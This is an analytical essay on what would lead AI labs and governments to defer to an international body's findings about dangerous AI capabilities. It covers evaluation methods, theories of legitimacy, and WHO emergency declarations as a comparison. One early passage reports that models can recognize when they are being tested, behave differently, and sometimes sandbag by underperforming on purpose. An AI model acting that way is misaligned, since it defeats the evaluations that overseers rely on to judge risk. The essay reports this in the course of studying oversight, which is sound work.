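# What would make an international scientific judgment about AI danger authoritative to labs and states

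## What it means to defer to a scientific judgment about AI danger

Labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Governments and a few independent groups run their own tests, and since February 2026 the United Nations has had a panel of 40 experts on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). Assessment bodies, institutions that examine the evidence on a technical risk and issue findings to others, have existed for decades in fields such as public health, nuclear energy and climate. Few can force anyone to do anything. When such a body reports that an AI model is dangerous, the lab that built the model and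 the state that hosts the lab may accept the finding, dispute it or ignore it. Their response depends partly on whether they think the body deserves to be believed.

### Dangerous-capability claims and the tests behind them

A dangerous-capability claim attributes an ability to a model, usually under certain conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety policy. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the threshold.

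A claim like this concerns a hazard, something able to cause harm. It does not establish the risk, which is how likely and how large the harm is under actual conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modeling as connecting the two by tracing the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how probable and how severe each one is. Two people can agree that Astra can break into well-defended systems and still disagree about the risk because only one of them trusts OpenAI's safeguards.

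The cheapest evidence comes from benchmarks, standardized tests for AI models. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US government's AI testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best models were right about 67% of the time. The models mostly answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the content of widely circulated tests, and their scores then overstate their ability.

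Secrecy solves only that problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, lists several others. Models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. They increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, and in experiments some have underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores also may not carry over to the real world. The independent evaluator METR (2026) recalled that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this would let novices do laboratory work they could not do before.

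Red-teaming is more flexible because experts trying to break a model's safeguards or get harmful output from it can adapt their attacks to that model. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use. A red team that finds nothing therefore shows little, especially if its access was limited, and Bengio and colleagues warn against reading such a result as evidence of low risk.

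Human trials address the question that METR raised by measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading models of the day, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

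With nine finishers in all, that result leaves the effect of AI uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each procedure. An analysis devised afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but its range also included no effect.

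Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and they necessarily knew whether they had AI, but it is hard to attribute an effect that large to their expectations.

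Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025, and both appeared in February 2026. If an assessment body had been asked then whether AI helps novices toward a biological weapon, it could have cited either one. The two results are consistent if AI helps much more with knowledge than with hands-on work, which is roughly how *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reconciles them. But the review also describes evidence that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. A careful trial takes months to run and more months to report, and by then labs have replaced the models it tested.

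Labs can get an answer faster by accepting a weaker one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a pre-launch version of Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The novices did not carry out their plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. The company still used it as one input in judging how much risk Beam would add.

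### Who makes the claims, and why others dispute them

Labs make most of these claims themselves, under safety frameworks that list the capabilities they worry about and the precautions each would trigger. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In the case of Astra, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, announced the result and chose the safeguards itself.

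Government institutes came next, with the United Kingdom and the United States both announcing AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early ones as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, after the executive order to rename AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, 2026,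 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*). Independent evaluators such as METR work outside both government and the labs but still collaborate with others. For example, a METR researcher was a senior author of the laboratory trial.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this, because the labs hold most of the evidence. A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. It may also have stronger, unreleased models. Most researchers cannot afford to repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Governments have not always been more open. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of its voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, but an official did not immediately disclose the metrics or how the results would be reported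 (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still not public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The tests are also new. NIST wrote in an early 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." Its guidance on measuring uplift was a first draft at the end of November, open for comment until February 22, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into component failures and estimate the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works poorly for AI because nobody can list in advance the ways a general-purpose system might fail. OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety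 cases for frontier AI training* that AI developers will struggle to match the evidence-based safety arguments of aviation and nuclear power, which it treats as an aspiration.

Labs and states have a stake in whether a model is judged dangerous. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a state that slows its labs may fall behind a rival. This gives others reason to doubt a lab that reports its own model is safe. They also have some reason to doubt a lab that reports its model is dangerous, since announcing that a model is frighteningly capable also advertises it.

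### Findings, decisions and deference

A finding is a body's statement of what is true, while a decision is about what to do. "This model can find and exploit unknown security flaws unaided" is a finding. "Do not release it" is a decision, which also depends on what the model is good for, who would bear the harm and how much risk is tolerable. Many people in the field try to keep the two separate. Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the government has to make the policy decisions that follow from a benchmark.

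Scientific measurement is hardest to separate from value judgment when a threshold is set. Calling a capability "dangerous" or "Critical" depends on a prior choice about how much risk is too much, so a lab can accept a scientific body's measurement but reject its threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate developers' choices about acceptable risk before a release.

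A lab or state defers to a scientific body when it acts on the body's finding because the body made it, and would otherwise have judged or acted differently. Deference differs from agreement, in which the lab or state already held the same view or reaches it by examining the evidence itself. It also differs from compliance, which means doing what a ruling requires for any reason, including fear of penalties. Someone who defers may well comply, but many people also comply with rulings they think are wrong.

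An invented example with some arithmetic may help. Suppose a lab delays a release whenever

*pH* + *F* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability it gives to the model being dangerous, *H* is the loss it would suffer if so, *F* is the penalty it expects for defying a ruling, and *C* is the cost of delay. Let *H* be $1 billion and *C* $200 million. The lab's own testers put *p* at 5%, so the expected loss is $50 million, and with no penalty in prospect the lab goes ahead. Now an assessment body reports that the model is dangerous. If a law attaches a $300 million fine to ignoring the report, the lab delays, but *p* has not moved, and this is compliance alone. If there is no fine, and the lab raises *p* to 30% simply because that body said so, the expected loss is $300 million and the lab delays out of deference. If it raises *p* to 30% because it reran the body's tests and got the same answer, it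 has been persuaded, and an anonymous memo with the same data would have done as well.

The practical test of deference is whether a lab or state acted differently because of who made the finding. The answer is always an estimate, because we cannot observe what it would have done otherwise. The best evidence is usually what the lab or state had said or planned beforehand, whether it had ignored the same finding from someone else, and what it gave up by going along. OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra do not count as deference, because the company was acting on its own finding.

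Deference is linked to legitimacy, a word with two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule on a matter, and in the sociological sense if its audience believes it has that right. Theories base the right on fair procedure, expertise or a record of being right, but an audience can believe in a body that has none of these and dismiss one that has them all. Araujo and colleagues credited the early safety institutes with a state-backed legitimacy that helped them bring governments together, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense. The same report recorded the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry might compromise their impartiality, which bears on their legitimacy in the normative sense.

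The American center shows how a scientific body's findings can be believed at home but not abroad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include testing adversaries' systems, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if its measurements are excellent, a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that an institution with those duties should be the judge.

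### Labs and states as audiences

Real deference is hard to identify because many people can hurt a lab, which gives it reasons to go along with a finding it does not believe. Lawmakers can, though so far they have asked for assessments without settling whose findings count. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers to assess severe risks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that both largely leave the methods undefined. Victims can sue, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how well existing liability law fits AI, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. A public finding of danger would at least make it harder for a lab to plead ignorance. Customers can take their business elsewhere, investors can worry about lawsuits, and staff can quit.

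States face pressure from their security services, their rivals and their voters. No court can readily compel them, since international courts have no police and generally hear cases only against states that have accepted their jurisdiction. A government that accepts a finding against one of its own labs may be helping a competitor, whereas it loses nothing by accepting a finding against a rival's lab and may even welcome it. A state's acceptance is therefore good evidence of deference only when the finding goes against its own interests.

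The number of states that matter here is also very small. Of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Those two governments can compel their labs to act, which no international body can do. The US government did so in June 2026 with its order against two Anthropic models. If a finding convinces a host government, that government may therefore order the lab to act on it, and an observer could not then infer from the lab's compliance whether it trusted the body that made the finding.

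## Three theories of why a body deserves deference

The lab in the invented example raised its estimate of danger from 5% to 30% on an assessment body's word. Such a change is sensible only if the body catches most real dangers and raises few false alarms. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed three main grounds for trusting a body in this way: the fairness of its procedure, the knowledge of its members and its past results. These often go together, so people seldom have to say which one they are relying on. But a body can have one without another, as when a panel of expert scientists meets in secret or a fair committee knows very little about its subject.

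### What a warning is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so a lab with no other information gives each model a 10% chance of being dangerous. One assessment body catches 80 of the 100 but also raises false alarms over 20% of the 900 safe models, or 180. Of its 260 warnings, 80 are right, so a warning should raise the lab's estimate from 10% to 31%. A second body catches the same 80 but raises false alarms over 40% of the safe models, or 360. Only 80 of its 440 warnings are right, so a warning from it should raise the estimate to 18%.

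Suppose a delay would cost $250 million and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of $1 billion. The lab should then delay whenever the chance of danger is above 25%. The expected loss from going ahead is $308 million after a warning from the steady body and $182 million after one from the jumpy body. The lab should therefore delay only after the steady body's warning, even though the two bodies are equally good at catching real dangers.

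The rule behind these numbers is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 9. A warning from the steady body multiplies them by 4, and one from the jumpy body multiplies them by 2. The lab needs a multiplier of at least 3 to reach a probability of 25%, so a body that detects 80% of dangerous models can raise false alarms on no more than about 27% of safe ones.

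A lab can also believe the steady body completely and still go ahead, if delay would hurt it, say, 35% as much as the loss would. So ignoring a warning is weak evidence of distrust. False alarms matter much less to a lab that wants reassurance. The chance of danger falls to 2.7% when the steady body clears a model and to 3.6% when the jumpy body does.

Real labs and governments cannot see these error rates. Under the expertise theory, they can infer them from what the body's members know, and under the track-record theory, from how the body has done before. The procedural theory is partly another way to infer the error rates and partly a case for deferring without knowing them.

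### Fair procedure

Procedural theory is at its best in explaining why states should accept rules they dislike. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, defend a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. States gain from institutions that coordinate what they do, but they disagree deeply about what justice requires of those institutions.
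2. If each state supported only institutions that met its own full standard of justice, no institution would have enough support. They need a less demanding standard that people with different moral views can share.
3. The consent of states cannot be that standard, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is worth more, but weak states often cannot afford to stay out, and voters have little control over distant officials. A global democracy does not exist.
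4. An institution therefore has the right to rule if it keeps the consent of democratic states, avoids serious injustice, does more good than the feasible alternatives, lives up to its own rules and goals, and gives outsiders the information they need to judge and challenge it.
5. People have a reason to comply with such an institution's rules whatever they think of any particular rule.

Buchanan and Keohane call the reason in step 5 content-independent. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. The standard depends partly on results, since an institution must do more good than the alternatives, but it depends mostly on procedure and openness. Outsiders can seldom tell directly whether an institution is effective or breaks its own rules, but they can tell whether it answers requests for information. If it persistently refuses, they may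 infer that it is hiding serious problems, much as a buyer does when the seller of a used car won't let a mechanic look at it.

Outside groups then have to use the information. Campaigners, researchers and journalists each hold different pieces, and officials cannot predict when someone will combine them, which gives officials a reason to behave. Buchanan and Keohane cite the United Nations Oil-for-Food program as an example of what can go wrong. The program let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The most damaging charge was that the UN had not followed its own accountability procedures.

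All this supports obeying a rule, but not believing a finding. A club member can wear the club tie just because the rules require it, but nobody can believe that a model is dangerous for that reason. The political philosopher David Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, we could toss a coin. A coin favors no one, and no lobby can capture it. But tossing one would flag about half of the dangerous models and about half of the safe ones, so a warning based on the toss would leave the odds of danger unchanged.

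A defender can reply that the procedures people usually call fair also prevent mistakes, because openness lets critics find errors and independent members have less reason to slant a result. This seems right, and Buchanan and Keohane similarly treat openness as a sign of qualities that outsiders cannot see. But this reply makes fairness evidence of accuracy, so a body that could demonstrate its accuracy another way would have less need of fairness.

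Fairness matters in its own right for the part of a ruling that is not factual. *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky, 1999), a survey of legitimacy in environmental law, cites an example from the lawyer David Wirth. Scientists can estimate how much exposure to a chemical would give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer, but choosing one in a million rather than one in a thousand is a matter of public policy. The threshold for a "dangerous" capability is the same sort of choice, and the people who will live with the consequences can reasonably want a say in it, however expert the body is.

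Applying the theory to AI raises two further difficulties. First, openness can defeat its own purpose, since publishing test questions spoils the test and publishing a working cyberattack helps attackers. Buchanan and Keohane accept that transparency sometimes does harm and propose only a strong presumption in its favor. Second, the standard gives special weight to the consent of democratic states and none to the consent of undemocratic ones, so an AI body could fully meet it while the Chinese government rejected all its findings. This is not a mistake in a theory about who has the right to rule, but the body would still lack one of the two audiences it most needs.

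### Knowing more than the audience

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave expertise theory its best-known foundation, the normal justification thesis. Raz begins with reasons that people already have. A lab, for example, has reason not to release a model that will help someone black out a city, whether or not anyone tells it so. An authority should base its directives on those reasons. It is legitimate for the lab if the lab would act on them more successfully by following the authority than by following its own judgment. The lab should then let the directive replace its own weighing of the reasons the directive covers, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh.

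A simple argument supports the last step, though it sounds extreme. Suppose the lab's own testers are right 70% of the time and the assessment body 80%. If the lab follows the body only when the two agree, it will be right 70% of the time, the same as without the body. It gains only by deferring to the body when they disagree. Bodansky compares this to accepting a court or an arbitrator, whose decision people agree to follow whether or not they think it correct.

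The comparison fits orders better than it fits findings. A lab may have evidence that the body has not seen, and it would then do better still by combining that evidence with the body's findings. Under expertise theory, a lab has good reason to move toward the body's view but seldom has reason to discard its own data.

Estlund objects to such theories on the grounds that being right does not make someone boss. A doctor may know much better than a patient what the patient should eat, but still has no right to decide it for them. Raz partly accommodates this objection by making an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they decide badly. Governments are quick to count national security among these matters.

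A body that only issues findings has an easier reply, because it gives no orders and so doesn't claim a right to command. But its findings can acquire legal force later. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1962, recommends food-safety standards that no state has to adopt. Under the trade agreements of the 1990s, as Bodansky describes them, a national rule that matches a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a stricter one needs scientific support. Some commentators then questioned the legitimacy of the Codex process. An AI body could face the same challenge if a legislature made its findings a trigger for halting releases.

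Even someone who accepts the theory has to work out who the experts are. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two specialists who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and other experts' opinions of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot check the premises. A novice who sees one specialist answer every objection while the other never does may reasonably infer that the first knows more. This inference is risky, because polished debaters and well-coached witnesses give the same impression.

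Counting experts is also less informative than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru says that *H* is true, a follower's agreement adds nothing, because the follower would have agreed just as readily had *H* been false. In general, the agreement of a second expert *Y* with a first expert *X* is evidence for *H* only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

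In the earlier example, the steady body's warning raises the chance of danger to 31%. If another body with the same error rates runs its own tests, makes its errors independently and also warns, the odds quadruple again and the chance reaches 64%. If the other body has only read and endorsed the steady body's report, the chance stays at 31%. Forty experts who all work from one lab's data may therefore provide much less evidence than forty who each gather their own, although they may still catch errors in how the lab read its data.

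An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because the novice has no unbiased expert for comparison.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns similar ideas into a checklist for citizens with a high-school education and access to the web. Under this checklist, citizens should rank people by expertise, from laypeople to leaders of the relevant field, giving much more weight to those who do active research in it. They should trust people less if they show signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, or evade accountability, for example by withholding data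 without good reason or repeating a claim while ignoring its refutation. They should then check whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgment if there is no consensus yet.

That advice is hard to follow for AI, because a lab with a finished model must either release it or hold it back, and suspending judgment does not settle which. The checklist's criteria also conflict here, since many of the people who know most about the leading models have worked for the labs that build them. A body that excludes everyone with a conflict of interest loses their knowledge, but including them gives critics an easy argument against it.

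Anderson found the checklist easy to apply to global warming, where a simple web search showed that experts agreed, yet many Americans did not accept what the experts said. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social networks that divide along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose testimony is inconvenient to their values. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the method itself. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the technical question on their own, but argues that judging the experts will not reliably lead them to a better-justified view either.

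Goldman distinguishes the problem novices face in judging experts from the one specialists face in judging each other, and labs are specialists. He borrows from the philosopher Philip Kitcher the idea of direct calibration, in which a scientist rates colleagues by comparing their opinions with his or her own. A lab will judge an assessment body in much this way. It will trust the body more when their test results match and less when they differ, so it will trust the body least in the cases where deference would make a difference. A government without much technical staff is closer to Goldman's novice, but it may well get its advice from the lab.

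### Having been right before

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge a specialist's claims today seems unable to say whether the same specialist was right yesterday. Goldman answers that claims become easier to check over time. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street will know. If someone makes many such claims that turn out true, and could not easily have done as well by guessing, the best explanation is that this person knows things the rest of us don't. We then have reason to believe the person's next claim without understanding the method behind it. The same inference can extend to other experts, because those who have proved themselves can train others and vouch for them.

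The political scientist Fritz Scharpf appealed to a different kind of success. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) explains that Scharpf was asking what could justify the European Union's authority, and that he distinguished democratic participation by the people from outcomes that solve problems for the people. Such outcomes don't depend only on whether a body's findings are true. True findings can help nobody if they arrive too late, and a false alarm can prompt a lab to fix a weakness that nobody had been looking for.

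The difficulty with relying on track records is that good ones take a long time to build. Goldman points out that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so repeated cures are unlikely to be luck. A ruling that a model is or is not dangerous has only two possible answers, and luck can go a long way. The steady body in the example is right about 800 models in every 1,000, and the jumpy one about 620. Suppose an outsider wants to tell a body that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. The outsider will accept a 5% risk of mistaking the 60% body for something better, and wants an 80% chance of recognizing the 80% body. The usual approximation gives the number of rulings needed as

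*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 33.

The body would have to get at least 25 of the 33 rulings right. Issuing 33 rulings at four a year would take more than eight years, and outsiders must eventually be able to check each one. The World Health Organization has declared far fewer than 33 international emergencies. By the time an AI body had finished, many of its rulings would concern models that nobody used any more.

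If a tenth of models are dangerous, a body that never warned about anything would be right 90% of the time and would outscore the steady one. A useful record therefore has to count misses separately from false alarms, and even 33 rulings would cover only about three dangerous models, too few to show much about misses.

A successful warning may also destroy the evidence that it was right, so a body may get visible credit for a correct warning mainly when somebody ignores it. Suppose labs heed all 260 of the steady body's warnings and hold those models back. Nothing bad happens, and outsiders cannot tell the 80 correct warnings from the 180 wrong ones. The public sees 260 expensive delays that seem to have prevented nothing, and 20 harmful releases that the body had cleared. The record of clearances does not help much either. The steady body is right about 97% of the models it clears and the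 jumpy body about 96%, so it would be very hard to tell them apart.

The best reply is to distinguish hazard from risk. If a body reports that a model can break into well-defended systems, other evaluators can check this in a sealed environment even if the lab never releases the model. If the lab holds the model back, only the prediction that somebody will use it to cause harm cannot be checked. A body could therefore build a record on specific, testable claims about capabilities, preferably ones that are hard to guess. A good record on those claims would still not show that it judges risk well.

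A body may acquire a bad record much faster than a good one. Bodansky suggests that an institution may not need notable success to be seen as legitimate, but that abject failure undermines its legitimacy. If so, track-record theory may better explain how bodies lose deference than how they gain it.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, offer a rival account in which they don't choose among the three theories. They studied efforts to get scientific knowledge used in decisions about the environment and development, and argue that information influences people only if they see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information answers a question the decision-maker faces, in time to be useful. Credible information rests on adequate evidence and argument. Legitimate information comes from a process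 that was unbiased and respected the values and interests of the people it affects. This is a narrower meaning of legitimacy than the right to rule.

Credibility covers most of the expertise and track-record theories, and legitimacy in this narrow sense covers most of the procedural theory. Salience adds a consideration that matters a great deal for AI. The laboratory trial of novices doing virus work was careful, but AI labs had moved on from the models it tested. A lab could believe every number in the trial and still be unsure what it implied about the model it was about to release.

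Cash and colleagues also argue that efforts to improve one of the three qualities can damage another. Adding countries to a panel may make it look fairer but slow it down. Keeping scientists away from officials may protect the scientists' credibility, but it also keeps them from learning what the officials need to know.

The account with three requirements implies that they do not substitute for each other. A body with superb science and an obviously unfair process should win no deference from the people it has excluded, however good its science becomes. Expertise theory implies the opposite, that better science should eventually be enough. The account has to rely on this difference to answer the objection that it can explain any outcome afterwards. Because it has no scale for measuring the requirements, someone could always say that a lab ignored a finding because one of the three was lacking.

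### What surveys can and cannot settle

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg tested whether procedure or performance makes the public regard international organizations as legitimate. Earlier studies had found evidence for both. Involving civil society groups seemed to increase the legitimacy of environmental bodies, while giving powerful states such as the US and Russia a special say seemed to reduce an organization's legitimacy. But much of that work used opinion surveys or text analysis, which cannot easily separate the effect of an organization's procedure from everything else people like or dislike about it.

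Dellmuth and colleagues therefore ran a survey experiment with nationally representative samples from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, about 5,700 people in all. They randomly assigned respondents to treatment and control groups and asked about the UN Security Council, the IMF and the UN's climate convention. They divided both procedure and performance into democratic, technocratic and fair qualities. For example, letting affected people take part is a democratic quality of procedure, and relying on expert committees is a technocratic one.

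Both procedure and performance affected people's beliefs about legitimacy, and so did all three kinds of quality within each. This counts against any theory on which only one thing matters to the public. More of the qualities mattered for the IMF than for the Security Council, and the fewest mattered for the climate convention. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, a plain-language account of the results, suggests that attitudes to climate bodies probably depend on people's existing beliefs and on cultural conflict, so institutional reform is unlikely to change them. If AI risk becomes as divisive as climate change, improving an assessment body may do little for its public standing, although nobody has run the experiment for AI.

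These results do not carry over easily to labs and governments. A survey respondent gives up nothing by calling an organization legitimate, whereas a lab that accepts a finding may lose months of sales. Labs also have their own test results, while the respondents had no private evidence about the IMF. The organizations in the experiment mostly make or negotiate decisions, and trusting them to do that is different from believing a technical claim on their word. The four countries include the United States but not China. Voters can put pressure on a government that ignores a finding, but the government may then comply without believing it.

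### What each theory predicts

If procedural theory is right about how labs and states behave, they would defer more readily to bodies in which they or their allies took part, even when a finding goes against them. A skeptical state would be more likely to accept a body's findings once it had a seat, even if the science had not changed. Labs and states that rejected a finding would complain about who sat on the panel, who paid for it or what it kept secret. It would count against the theory if states routinely accepted the findings of closed and unrepresentative bodies, or rejected findings they had helped to write.

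If the expertise theory is right, labs and states will defer to a body more when it knows much more than they do. Governments with few specialists will defer most, and labs will defer least about their own models, except where the body knows something they do not, such as how a rival's model did on the same test or what an intelligence service has learned about attackers. Those who refuse to defer will object to the body's methods and data. It would count against the theory if a well-informed audience deferred while poorly informed ones refused.

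Track-record theory predicts that a new body will get little deference whatever its membership, that deference will grow over many rulings, and that it will drop after a conspicuous mistake. It also predicts that critics will bring up old errors even when they are irrelevant to the new question. If a new body won immediate acceptance, or an old one kept its standing through repeated failures, something other than its record would have to explain it. Cash and colleagues' account adds that even a trusted body can be expected to fail when its findings come late or answer the wrong question.

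A much simpler hypothesis is that labs and states accept findings that suit them and find fault with the rest. They might object to procedure, methods or old mistakes, whichever is easiest, so their stated reasons are weak evidence for any of the theories. A theory of deference explains more than this hypothesis only in cases where somebody accepted a finding that went against their interests and that they could have ignored without penalty.

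## The World Health Organization's emergency declarations

Disease outbreaks are a good place to study whether governments accept international scientific judgments. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international emergency, and it usually advises governments to keep their borders open when it does. Following that advice can be politically difficult when frightened voters want the borders shut, and WHO cannot punish a government that ignores it.

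### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's authority comes from its *International Health Regulations* (2005), which took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may amount to an international emergency. WHO can also follow up on reports from other sources, but it has to ask the government to verify them, and it has no right to send inspectors. If the government declines its help, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

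The regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that

1. poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and
2. potentially requires a coordinated international response.

They set no minimum number of cases or deaths and do not define "extraordinary."

WHO's Director-General normally consults the affected government and then convenes an Emergency Committee. For each outbreak, the Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster of outside experts, including one nominated by the affected country. The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing the committee's advice. Under the regulations, the Director-General must consider the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread, and the risk of interference with international traffic. The traffic criterion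 is odd because it makes whether an emergency exists depend partly on how other governments are likely to react.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. Article 43, the subject of Taylor and Yamin's *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (2020), lets governments take additional measures if the measures are based on scientific principles and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. A government that turns travelers away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. The regulations contain no sanctions, and disputes go to arbitration only if the governments involved agree.

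A government can accept WHO's finding that a disease is an emergency and still reject the advice that comes with it. It may even reject the advice because it accepts the finding, as when it closes its border to keep the disease out after WHO has advised against border closures.

### The declarations from 2009 to 2026

| Declared | Outbreak | Reported at the time | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
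| April 25, 2009 | H1N1 influenza | About 25 confirmed cases in Mexico and the US | In favor |
| May 5, 2014 | Polio | 68 cases that year | In favor |
| August 8, 2014 | Ebola, West Africa | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths | In favor |
| February 1, 2016 | Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | Clusters in Brazil, after an earlier one in French Polynesia | In favor |
| July 17, 2019 | Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 2,500 cases, nearly 1,700 deaths | In favor, after declining three times |
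| January 30, 2020 | COVID-19 | About 7,800 cases, fewer than 100 outside China | In favor, after a split the week before |
| July 23, 2022 | Mpox | More than 16,000 cases, 5 deaths | Nine against, six in favor |
| August 14, 2024 | Mpox, mainly in Congo | More than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in Congo that year | In favor |
| May 17, 2026 | Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected | Met afterwards and agreed |

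In 2009 WHO named only the committee's chair, saying that anonymity protected the other members from pressure. The following June, Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had taken money from companies that made them. WHO had not disclosed those ties. By then governments had spent heavily on drugs and vaccines for an illness that proved mild in most people, and critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm. WHO released the committee's names that August. An outside review led by Harvey Fineberg in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions but criticized the secrecy.

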